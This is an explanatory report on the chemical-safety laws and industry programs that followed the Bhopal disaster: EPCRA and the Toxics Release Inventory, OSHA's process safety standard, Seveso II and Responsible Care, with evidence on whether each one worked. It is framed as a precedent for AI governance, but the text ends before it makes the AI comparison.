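# Laws and industry programs after the Bhopal disaster as precedents for governing AI

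## What happened at Bhopal, and what did the right-to-know law change?

The Bhopal disaster was a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, on the night of 2–3 December 1984. It killed thousands of people and remains the largest chemical accident in industrial history. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American firm Union Carbide held 50.9 percent. Over the next twelve years, the US Congress, US regulators, the European Union, chemical engineers and the chemical industry introduced measures to prevent such accidents or limit their harm. Some writers on AI governance now cite these measures, especially the industry's Responsible Care program, as a precedent for AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Their value as a precedent depends on what each measure required and achieved.

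### The leak and its American sequel

The Bhopal plant made methyl isocyanate (MIC), an intermediate for a pesticide, and stored it in two large tanks. MIC reacts with water and gives off heat, slowly at first and then violently. Eckerman and Børsen (2018), in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, give the sequence that most accounts share. A supervisor from another unit, who did not know the MIC plant, told untrained workers to run a water hose into the pipes for several hours. Nobody inserted the slip blind, a disc that stops the water from going the wrong way. Toward midnight workers noticed MIC in the air, but staff did nothing because leaks were common. Then one of the tanks began to rumble. By the time the main alarm facing the city sounded, at about 2 a.m., injured people were already reaching the hospital. Union Carbide disputes that the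 water came through the pipes this way and maintains that a disgruntled worker put it directly into the tank.

However the water got in, the equipment that should have contained the reaction was not working. Union Carbide's own investigation found that the cooling system was out of use, as was the scrubber, which should have neutralized escaping gas. The tank's high-temperature alarm did not work, and the spare tank meant to take the contents was not empty. A company audit in May 1982 had listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, but concluded that nothing required immediate correction.

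Eckerman and Børsen give estimates of 3,000 to 10,000 deaths in the first weeks. The official figure in 1991 was 3,928, but they think it more likely that at least 8,000 people died within the first days. A firm count is probably impossible because hospital assistants were ordered to stop counting and police put bodies in the river without registering them. More than 500,000 people breathed the gas. Most of those who fled ran in the same direction as the wind. The hospital's doctors were unprepared for such an emergency, and company doctors told them the gas was "just like tear gas."

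Union Carbide first defended itself by saying that the equipment at Bhopal matched the equipment at its American plant. It had to withdraw the claim after staff at the American plant objected, but if true, the claim would have given that plant's neighbors reason to worry. On 11 August 1985, a Union Carbide plant at Institute, West Virginia, released a cloud of two chemicals used to make another pesticide. The release injured six workers and sent more than a hundred residents to the hospital, according to *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)*, a chronology by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nobody died. *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf 1996) recounts that the company had not alerted the local authorities, because its officials did not believe the gas would leave the site. In both Bhopal and Institute, officials were unsure what substance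 they were dealing with and how to protect people from it. In 1985 the EPA counted more than 6,900 toxic releases in the United States over the previous five years, with 135 deaths.

### The responses

The main responses came in this order:

- 1985: American chemical engineers set up a center for process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes.
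- 1986: Congress passes the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA).
- 1989: The US chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, makes Responsible Care a condition of membership.
- 1992: The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues its process safety standard for workplaces with highly hazardous chemicals.
- 1996: The European Union adopts Seveso II, a directive on major chemical accidents.

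EPCRA is a disclosure rule, which requires firms to publish or report facts about a hazard but does not limit the hazard. The OSHA standard and much of Seveso II are management-based rules, which require firms to analyze their own hazards and run a plan to control them but do not specify the technical means. Responsible Care is industry self-regulation, in which firms set their own rules, usually through a trade association, without any law requiring it. The engineering center writes guidance that no one is required to follow.

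### How EPCRA works

Before Bhopal, a grassroots movement had won state and local laws that gave workers and residents information about chemical hazards. New Jersey and California had such laws before the federal one. When the gas leaked at Bhopal, Congress was revising Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up toxic waste sites. It attached EPCRA to that revision despite heavy opposition from industry and the Reagan administration's EPA, and the president signed it on 17 October 1986. The act leaves state and local laws in force, so states can require more than Congress did, and several have.

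The first part of the act covers emergency planning. Each governor appoints a state commission, which divides the state into districts and names a local emergency planning committee for each. Each committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health professionals, plant representatives, community groups and the media. Any plant that holds more than a set amount of an "extremely hazardous substance" must notify the state commission, appoint a coordinator and give the committee whatever it needs to write an emergency plan. The committee reviews the plan every year. Congress provided no federal money for planning, and Wolf found that at least 32 states gave their local committees none either.

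A second duty, which covers accidents, directly addresses the failure at Institute. If more than a set quantity of a listed chemical escapes beyond the plant boundary, the plant must immediately notify the state commission and the local committee. That quantity is one pound for the most dangerous substances and up to 10,000 pounds for others.

Plants must also report the hazardous chemicals they store. A site that keeps more than 10,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical, or more than 500 pounds of an extremely hazardous one (the threshold is lower for some substances), must send the state commission, the local committee and the fire department either safety data sheets, which describe each chemical's dangers, or a list of the chemicals. It must also send them an inventory every year. The basic form groups chemicals by type of hazard and gives rough totals. A more detailed form, which the authorities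 can request, names each chemical and its location.

The best-known part of EPCRA is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of the chemicals plants release in ordinary operation, whether or not they have an accident. The original rule applied to manufacturers with ten or more full-time workers that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. Each plant reports annually how much of the chemical it released into air, water and soil and how much it sent elsewhere as waste. The list began with 320 chemicals and passed 600 in 1994. EPCRA was the first federal law on toxic releases to require the EPA to put the results in a computer database open to anyone.

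Companies feared for their trade secrets, and the act includes a narrow exception to protect them. According to the EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, a firm can withhold only a chemical's specific identity. It must substantiate the trade secret claim and still report the chemical's general class. The exception does not apply to emergency notices, and health professionals can obtain the identity when they need it to treat someone. Of the more than 19,000 plants that filed in the first year of the TRI, 28 claimed a trade secret.

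None of these provisions limits how much of a chemical a plant can store or release, though other laws may limit releases. A plant complies with EPCRA as long as it reports, and the penalties, up to $25,000 per violation in the TRI's case, are for failing to report. The act addresses the lack of information that left doctors at Bhopal not knowing what they were treating and residents fleeing in the direction the wind was blowing, but it would not have required the plant to switch its scrubber back on.

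### What publication did

The first TRI reports, which covered 1987, were due in July 1988. More than 19,000 facilities submitted over 74,000 reports, one per chemical, and the EPA published the national results in June 1989, according to its *TRI Program Milestones*.

The EPA believed that the rule covered nearly 30,000 companies, which meant that about one in three had not reported. Wolf found that the share was still around 30 percent in the mid-1990s. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 1990 that most of the failures to report were unintentional and came from small and medium-sized manufacturers that had not heard of the requirement. It also blamed weak enforcement, because the EPA had two full-time staff working on the program in each of its regions. One estimate was that the first year's count missed as much as 95 percent of emissions,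 but this was a guess, made when little was known about the true total.

The reports that plants did file contain their own estimates, not measurements, so a fall from one year to the next can mean that a plant released less or that it changed its way of estimating. Enforcement did little to show which had happened. Nearly all of the 832 complaints that the EPA issued over the TRI between 1988 and 1993 concerned plants that had filed nothing, so a plant that filed a wrong number ran little risk of a complaint.

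The numbers were imperfect, but they got attention. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted to the June 1989 release. He used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price that overall market movement would predict. Shares of companies in the inventory did worse than expected when the figures came out, which suggests that investors had received bad news they did not already have. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the size of the reaction differed among them.

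Residents also seem to have learned from the TRI. Earlier research had found that its information did not influence household behavior, but Sanders, who inferred people's concern about pollution from house prices, found that households revised their beliefs about how polluted their surroundings were when the inventory grew. Local newspapers probably affect what residents learn. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, looked at 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009. The more newspapers there were near one of these plants, the more press coverage its toxic emissions received, so two plants that file identical reports can face quite different amounts of scrutiny.

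It is much harder to show that publication made plants cleaner. Reported emissions fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA has credited the TRI with prompting industry to act. But there was no national record of toxic emissions before the TRI, so the fall can't be compared with an earlier trend. Other laws were also changing. Most obviously, Congress added provisions on toxic air pollution to the Clean Air Act in 1990. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, treated the claim that disclosure reduced emissions as a common belief that still needed testing, and observed that existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies. A drop in a company's share price gives its managers a reason to cut emissions but doesn't show that they did. The 40 percent fall is best read as an upper limit on the effect of disclosure,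 assuming the plants' estimates were right and emissions would not otherwise have grown.

The more recent decline raises the same difficulty. For 2023 the EPA counted 21,669 reporting facilities and 3.3 billion pounds of releases, 21 percent less than ten years earlier. About two-thirds of the releases by weight were land disposal, mostly from metal mines. The biggest cut in air releases came from electric utilities, where only plants that burn coal or oil have to report, so a utility that replaces coal with gas lowers the national total whatever its reasons for switching. The EPA announced these figures under the title *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). Releases did fall over the decade, but Borst (2025), in *EPA*, pointed out that they had risen about 2 percent since 2022 and about 10 percent since 2021.

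The inventory has survived several changes of government. A 2006 rule let more plants use a shorter, less informative form, but Congress reversed the rule in 2009. The EPA (2025) released preliminary 2024 data from more than 21,000 facilities on schedule in August 2025. In February 2026 the EPA (2026) added another of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, bringing the number of PFAS on the list to 206. Plants must send their first reports on the new chemical by July 2027.

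*The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the agency had left its cancer-risk estimates out of the latest update to its national air pollution data, while still releasing the raw pollution figures. Researchers had used those estimates to identify 23 sterilization plants whose emissions raised the cancer risk of people nearby. The TRI is a separate program and continues, but its totals are also in pounds, and residents need similar estimates to judge the danger.

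### West, Texas

The emergency-planning half of EPCRA started slowly. About 40 percent of the 3,808 local committees required to produce a plan by October 1988 missed the deadline. The hardest test came on 17 April 2013, when a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a distributor in West, Texas. Volunteer firefighters went in close with hoses, and people parked at the high school to watch. Some twenty minutes after the first reports of smoke, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people.

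EPCRA clearly covered the site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), found that the company held 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, when the planning threshold was 500 pounds. It also held at least 80,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, when the reporting threshold was 10,000 pounds. The county had had a planning committee since 1992, which met four times a year and had an emergency plan that was supposed to list every such site, but West Fertilizer was not on the list. The company also did not appear on the attendance roster of any committee meeting in more than 21 years.

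Much of this resulted from one exemption in EPCRA, which excuses fertilizer "held for sale by a retailer to the ultimate customer" from the inventory reports. The county committee concluded, and the state commission agreed, that the exemption covered West Fertilizer. They were wrong, because the exemption does not cover the planning duty, which the ammonia alone triggered, and because the EPA does not apply it to chemicals that a dealer blends, as this one did. But the EPA had published little general guidance on the point, and the Board said the agency should write some. The EPA agreed in September 2016. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, it next contacted the Board about this in February 2022, when it sent a draft factsheet.

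The company had reported its ammonia every year, to the fire department among others, and its 2012 inventory listed the ammonium nitrate. It did not send the data sheet on ammonium nitrate's hazards, and EPCRA does not automatically require one, as Northern Ag Network's *West Blast Preventable, Others at Risk* noted from the Board's findings. The fire department had done no planning or training for the site and was probably unaware that the fertilizer could detonate, according to Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*. Two months before the explosion, the company burned some pallets and brush without telling the intermediate school nearby, and the school evacuated.

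One explosion is not enough to judge how well thousands of committees perform, and when a committee's plan works, there is no disaster to investigate. Still, the failures at West were ordinary: a misread exemption, a form filed late, and a meeting nobody from the company attended. With a complete file and some training, the firefighters might have known to stay back. But the ammonium nitrate would still have been in plywood bins inside a wood-framed building, because EPCRA did not require the company to store it more safely.

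## How did accident prevention become a legal duty, and did it work?

EPCRA required plants to report their hazards, and the next rules required them to work out how their processes could fail and to act on what they found. The ideas behind those later rules started as advice that engineers wrote for one another.

### From guidance to law

In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety to develop and spread technical information on preventing major accidents. The Center became known for its guidelines on managing process safety, which cover plant design and how a company tracks its hazards, its equipment and the changes it makes.

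OSHA reached a similar view through its inspections. After Bhopal it investigated the American producers and users of MIC and found that its standards dealt mostly with routine exposure to chemicals and did little to prevent a large sudden release. In response to the Institute leak, it ran special inspections at a small group of chemical plants and concluded that inspectors had to examine management systems as well as pipes and tanks. The report on those inspections advised against rules that specify equipment, because they "tend to freeze technology." A consulting group and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, then wrote similar recommended practices.

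Accidents kept the subject in front of Congress. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the final rule with its official explanation, names these American ones alongside Bhopal:

- PEPCON, Nevada, 1988: 2 deaths and 350 injuries.
- Phillips 66, Texas, October 1989: 24 deaths and 132 injuries.
- Arco Chemical, July 1990: 17 deaths.
- BASF, July 1990: 2 deaths and 41 injuries.
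- IMC, May 1991: 8 deaths and 128 injuries.

OSHA had already proposed a process safety standard in July 1990, four months before Congress ordered it to issue one in the Clean Air Act Amendments. The amendments listed 14 things the standard had to require at a minimum. OSHA could therefore no longer drop the rule or leave out any of those requirements. The standard took effect on 26 May 1992.

By then the Center had been publishing for several years, so OSHA's survey of existing practice gives some idea of what guidance alone had achieved. The agency expected the standard to affect 24,939 workplaces in 127 industry groups, and it found no group in which firms already complied in full, though some firms did well on particular provisions. OSHA concluded that voluntary standards did not protect all workers. The gap between existing practice and the standard was wide, although OSHA was arguing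 for its own rule, and many of the workplaces were outside the chemical industry and may never have seen the Center's guidelines.

### The fourteen elements

The standard applies to any process that holds more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or reactive chemical, and to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. For MIC the threshold is 250 pounds. Retail facilities and oil and gas drilling are exempt. Ammonium nitrate, which exploded at West, is not on the list.

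The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, has 14 elements, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Understanding the process. The employer compiles written safety information on the chemicals, technology and equipment, and a team then carries out a hazard analysis, which it must update at least every five years. Employees must have a say in the analysis and access to the results. Trade secrecy is no reason to withhold information from the people doing the work.
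- Running it. This group includes written operating procedures, training (with a refresher at least every three years), duties toward contractors, and permits for welding and other work that makes sparks.
- Keeping it safe as it ages and changes. The employer inspects and repairs critical equipment ("mechanical integrity"), reviews changes before making them ("management of change"), and checks new or modified facilities before startup.
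- Preparing for failure and learning from it. The employer keeps an emergency plan, starts investigating any actual or potential catastrophic release within 48 hours, and audits its own compliance every three years.

The hazard analysis is the core of the standard, and OSHA expected it to account for 53 percent of costs in the first five years. The employer chooses the method, such as a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the process section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure were higher or lower than intended. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations and document how. But OSHA does not approve the analysis, and the company's own employees can do the audit that is due every three years.

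### One safeguard, traced through the standard

On the night of the Bhopal leak, the refrigeration system for the MIC tanks was out of use. Cold MIC reacts with water more slowly, so a working system would have given operators more time to respond. The OSHA standard did not apply to the plant.

The company would first have had to record the effects of mixing MIC with any foreseeable contaminant, the safe temperature limits, and the consequences of exceeding them. Its hazard analysis would then have had to consider what happens when a safeguard fails. Water in the tank and loss of cooling are obvious cases to include, and a competent team would have asked which safeguards remained if both happened together. At Bhopal, those were a scrubber, an alarm and a spare tank, and none was in a condition to help.

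The management of change element applies most directly to the decision to stop the refrigeration. The standard exempts only a "replacement in kind," and shutting down a safeguard is not one. Before doing it, the company would have had to address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it would last, what had to change in the operating procedures, and who had to authorize it. It would also have had to inform and train the affected workers.

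Mechanical integrity rules would have helped less than one might expect. They require tanks, piping, vent systems, controls, alarms and pumps to be sound, but a refrigeration system that someone has deliberately switched off may still be sound. The rules apply more clearly to the broken high-temperature alarm, because the employer would have had to either repair it before using the tank again or take other steps to operate safely in the meantime.

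The standard does not require refrigeration, so it would not have obliged the company to turn the cooling back on. A manager could have written that the saving justified the risk, but would have had to sign the form. Workers would also have known about the decision, and an inspector could have asked to see the reasoning. These requirements help a good deal in a company that takes the paperwork seriously or expects an inspector, but they may help very little in others.

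### The EPA's companion program

OSHA protects workers, and the 1990 amendments also required the EPA to protect people outside the plant. The EPA issued its Risk Management Program in 1996. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes three levels of duty. The lowest is for processes that have had no recent accident that affected people or the environment off-site and have no public places, such as schools, within reach of a worst-case release. The highest includes every regulated process that also falls under the OSHA standard, and its prevention rules are "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's.

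The EPA adds requirements that concern people outside the plant. A plant must model its worst-case release, coordinate its emergency response with local responders, and send the EPA a risk management plan that includes its recent accident history. The program is therefore partly a disclosure rule, and these plans are the source of the accident counts that both sides now argue over.

### Seveso II

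Europe had begun legislating earlier. In July 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over nearby towns. This accident and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people, led to the first Seveso Directive in 1982. A directive binds the member states, which then write its requirements into national law.

Seveso II, Directive 96/82/EC, replaced the original Seveso Directive in 1996. It sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances present. For MIC, the upper tier starts at 150 kilograms. Lower-tier operators must notify the authorities, write a major-accident prevention policy and carry it out. Upper-tier operators must also submit a safety report demonstrating that they have identified their major hazards, taken the necessary measures and put a safety management system into effect. They must review the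 report at least every five years and draw up an emergency plan for the site. The public authorities draw up a plan for the surrounding area, and both plans must be tested at least every three years.

So far this resembles the two American programs combined, but Seveso II requires more of the authorities. They must examine the safety report and tell the operator their conclusions. They must inspect upper-tier sites every year unless they have a systematic program that justifies a different interval. They must also prohibit operation where the operator's measures are seriously deficient. People who could be affected by an accident must receive information on what to do, without having to ask.

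The directive also places duties on member states, which must take major accidents into account in their land-use policies, with the long-term aim of keeping appropriate distances between hazardous sites and homes or public places. The OSHA standard has no equivalent, and Bhopal's influence is clearest here. The preamble to Seveso II cites Bhopal and Mexico City, where a gas depot exploded two weeks before the Bhopal leak, as evidence of the danger of having such sites close to homes. Bhopal had already contributed to amendments of the first directive in the late 1980s, along with a 1986 warehouse fire in Basel, Switzerland, that poisoned the Rhine. The preamble attributes the emphasis on management systems instead to an analysis of accidents within Europe, most of which came from managerial or organizational failings.

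Seveso III (Directive 2012/18/EU) replaced Seveso II in June 2015. It kept the two tiers, adopted the EU's new system for classifying chemicals, and strengthened inspections and the public's right to information.

### Did accidents fall?

In 1992, OSHA estimated that major accidents with hazardous materials had killed an average of 330 people a year between 1983 and 1990, excluding three states that already had their own rules. It predicted that the standard would prevent 40 percent of such deaths in each of its first five years and 80 percent, or 264 deaths a year, in each of the next five.

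The starting figure looks too high. It implies about 2,640 deaths in eight years, while the five American accidents listed above killed 53 people. Either most of the deaths happened in small accidents that drew little attention, or OSHA's consultants adjusted the numbers in its injury database too far upward. OSHA also predicted that by the second five years, firms would spend about $406 million and save $1.44 billion a year from fewer stoppages and less damage. If that was right, thousands of firms had been passing up a profitable investment.

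Later figures do not show whether OSHA's forecast came true. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigns for stricter rules, counts 113 deaths in more than 2,800 incidents at sites in the EPA program since 2004. That is about five deaths a year, far below the 66 that OSHA expected to remain. But the two figures cover different sites, chemicals and kinds of accident, which may explain most of the gap.

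The trend within the EPA program is more informative. Reported accidents fell from 147 at 12,396 facilities in 2014 to 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023, or from about 12 per thousand facilities to 7. It is hard to credit the rules for this improvement, because the period began long after the core rules took effect and there is no comparison group. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, cites an analysis in which accidents involving dangerous chemicals rose by 57 percent between 2021 and 2025. Both trends could be real, since much of the rise may have come after the EPA's figures end in 2023, and the analysis may also count different accidents.

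European data have the same weakness. Member states report major accidents to the European Commission, and the count has been roughly 30 a year since about 2000, on more than 10,000 sites. The EU and the US use different thresholds for a reportable accident, so the lower European rate doesn't necessarily mean that European sites are safer. The count stayed flat while the number of sites grew, but part of that growth came from new countries joining the EU, so the lower number of accidents per site is not clear evidence that prevention improved.

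### Texas City and Longview

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened to the air, and its vapor ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contract workers in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180.

The OSHA standard covered the unit and addressed the kinds of failures involved in the accident. BP had the required systems on paper. However, the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found in its 2007 report that instruments on the tower were not working properly, that BP had not completed its own management-of-change review for the trailers, and that managers had taken a low rate of everyday injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. The Board also found that in the ten years before the explosion, OSHA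 had carried out only nine comprehensive process safety inspections in its targeted industries, none of them at a refinery. OSHA began a national inspection program for refineries in 2007.

Texas City is good evidence that a management-based rule can fail when nobody checks how companies manage safety. It is weaker evidence against the standard itself, because there are no investigation reports on the accidents that the standard prevented at other refineries.

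The standard can also miss dangerous chemicals that are not on OSHA's list. In May 2026 a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic liquid for pulping wood, killing 11 workers. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) reported the Board's finding that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier. The company neither made the recommended repairs nor took the tank out of use. The standard's mechanical integrity element was written for this situation, but it probably did not apply to the tank because the main ingredients of white liquor, sodium hydroxide and sodium sulfide, are not on the list.

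### Why the question is so hard to answer

The best evidence that management-based rules change what firms do comes from pollution laws. Lori Bennear, an economist, studied 14 US states that required plants to analyze their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), she used the TRI to compare plants in those states with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws. Plants under the laws cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more, although the effect faded after about six years.

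Merely making firms look at a problem seems to have led many of them to fix some of it, which is encouraging. Perhaps the effect faded because the first analysis finds the cheap improvements and later ones find less. But the result may not carry over to accidents. Routine pollution costs a firm money every day in wasted material, so a plan to reduce it can pay for itself within a year. A plan to prevent an explosion that may never happen gives managers no such reward.

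Bennear could detect an effect because every plant in the TRI reports data every year. Serious accidents are too rare to measure a rule's effect this way. Suppose a state averages one a year and a new rule halves the rate. Over five years the state should have two or three accidents instead of five. But if accidents happen independently, chance alone would give the state two or fewer about one time in eight even if the rule did nothing, and five or more about one time in nine even if it worked. The deadliest accidents are rarer still, but they can account for much of the death toll. The 15 deaths at Texas City equal more than an eighth of all the deaths that Earthjustice counts over two decades.

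New Jersey requires plants to consider safer technology. In 2019 the EPA compared accident rates there and in similar jurisdictions with the national rate, saw no benefit, and dropped a federal version of the requirement. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The later judgment is sounder, because the 2019 comparison could hardly have detected a benefit even if there was one.

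### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The OSHA standard is still essentially the 1992 rule. President Obama ordered a review in August 2013, a few months after the explosion in West, Texas. OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* lists a request for information that December, a small-business panel in 2016 and a public meeting in October 2022, but no proposed rule.

The EPA's program has changed direction with each administration. Most of the 2017 amendments never took effect, a 2019 rule removed or softened many of them, and a 2024 rule restored much of what was lost, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The 2024 rule required all refineries and chemical manufacturers at the program's highest level to analyze safer technologies. It also went beyond the management-based approach by requiring those with a recent accident,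 a close industrial neighbor or a particularly dangerous refining process using hydrofluoric acid to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. A single accident would also trigger an outside audit. Plants had until May 2027 to comply with most of these requirements.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed to undo much of it. Only new processes would need the safer-technology analysis, and no plant would have to act on the result. The agency would either abolish the outside audits or keep them for ten years, but only for plants with two accidents in five years. It expects the changes to save about $235 million to $242 million a year, about 70 percent of it from safeguards that plants would no longer have to install.

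The EPA argues that accidents have been falling and that no specific data show the 2024 requirements would reduce them further. Accidents fell under the older rules, so the decline supports those rules. The data are missing mainly because the 2024 requirements have hardly ever been in force. A regulator may reasonably decide that an unproven measure isn't worth its cost, but it can't treat missing data as a finding that the measure fails. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) wrote in August that it expected a final rule later in the year, and in late September the rule was still a proposal.

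The Chemical Safety Board has no power to regulate. Congress authorized it in the same 1990 amendments, and it began work in 1998. The White House has repeatedly tried to abolish it, most recently in the budget for 2027 (CSB, *Budget Request FY 2027*). Congress has refused each time, and gave the Board $14 million for 2026 (Safety and Health Magazine, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The House draft for 2027 had the same amount as of July, when Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez urged the Senate to match it (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board*, 2026). Three of the Board's five seats were vacant when it took on the Longview investigation (OPB, 2026).

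In November 2026, the Chemical Safety Board renewed a warning about equipment that lets operators shut off a leak from a safe distance. It had linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations on the subject to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

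## Did Responsible Care make its members cleaner or safer?

The chemical industry had its own program, Responsible Care, in place before OSHA finished its standard. It covers many of the same subjects, but the firms wrote the rules themselves, and for about fifteen years the program did not require outside checks on whether American members followed them. Researchers have found no sign that the program made members' plants cleaner than other chemical plants, and some evidence that it made them dirtier. The program may have prevented accidents in the 1990s, though probably far fewer than the best-known estimate suggests.

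### A shared reputation

Responsible Care began in Canada. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured how opinions of the company changed with distance from its plants. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, people within six kilometers had a view of Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the whole chemical industry. Another firm's leak could therefore damage Dow's reputation even if Dow ran its own plants perfectly.

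The Canadian trade association adopted a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared a judge would hold them to it after an accident. The association made the commitment a condition of membership in 1984, the year of Bhopal and of a poll that showed wide public distrust. It hoped voluntary action would forestall stricter regulation.

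The American association, now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted its own version in October 1989. Its members had the same problem as Dow Canada. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

Researchers call this kind of shared reputation a reputation commons, because one firm's accident can damage it for the others, much as one fisherman can deplete a shared fishery. Every firm gains from the industry's better name whether or not it spends on safety, so each has a reason to free ride and leave the spending to others. A firm with a bad record may also join a program to shield itself from criticism, or adopt the rules without following them.

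Some scholars think a program can overcome this without formal penalties, because executives can shame laggards in meetings, members can teach one another cheap improvements, and new norms can take hold. A very large firm may also have so much at stake that it pays for improvements even if others don't. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that lessons from fisheries are hard to apply here, because overfishing hurts the fishermen directly, but pollution hurts a chemical firm's reputation only if people hear about it. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution.

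### What members agreed to do

The American program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale. The codes listed more than 100 management practices. They required firms to carry out certain activities but set no results for them to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste and releases without giving an amount. King and Lenox noted that a firm could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

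Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently broke the rules, but it had expelled none by the time of the 2000 study, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The Canadian association was somewhat stricter. It introduced external verification in 1994 and asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach.

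In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy group, called 192 member facilities of the American program and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. The association added a review by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

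### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox made the first large statistical test of the program. They used Toxics Release Inventory reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, they first weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. One pound of the most dangerous, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's emissions from its number of employees, its narrow sector and the year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by production.

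Large, well-known firms that specialized in chemicals were more likely to join. So were firms that polluted more than others in their sector and firms in heavily polluting sectors. This creates a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members caused by who joins rather than by what the program does. Dirty firms may have joined to hide their poor records, or because they had the most to learn. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

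In the basic regressions, members also improved more slowly than other firms. Their scores improved by 0.045 less per year, a small but statistically significant gap on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared individual plants, the gap was 0.021.

They then added firm fixed effects, which remove any lasting difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. The gap between members and non-members was no longer significant, but this does not show that members had kept pace. At the firm level the gap grew to 0.070, though the estimate became much less certain because it now depended only on firms that joined or left during the period. Even at the favorable end of the 95 percent confidence interval, members had an advantage of only about 0.01. King and Lenox were therefore right to be more confident that the program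 brought no large benefit than that it did harm.

### Did members speed up after 1990?

A second set of regressions compared the years before and after the program began. The outcome was the yearly proportional fall in a firm's or plant's toxicity-weighted emissions, so 0.10 means roughly ten percentage points. The last column of this table is the sum of the first two.

| Regression | Change in non-members' yearly improvement after 1990 | Difference for members | Members' net change |
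|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, basic | 0.108 | -0.091 | 0.017 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | 0.119 | -0.108 | 0.011 |
| Plants, basic | 0.131 | -0.074 | 0.057 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | 0.193 | -0.086 | 0.107 |

King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster after 1990 than before. Their firm-level results support this, since the net change of 0.011 is close to zero. But their plant-level results with fixed effects show members' plants improving about eleven percentage points a year faster after 1990, a considerable gain. The largest members may have done better than the small ones, which would affect the plant-level results more because a company with forty plants counts forty times in those regressions and once in the firm-level ones. King and Lenox did not test this explanation, or whether the net changes differ from zero.

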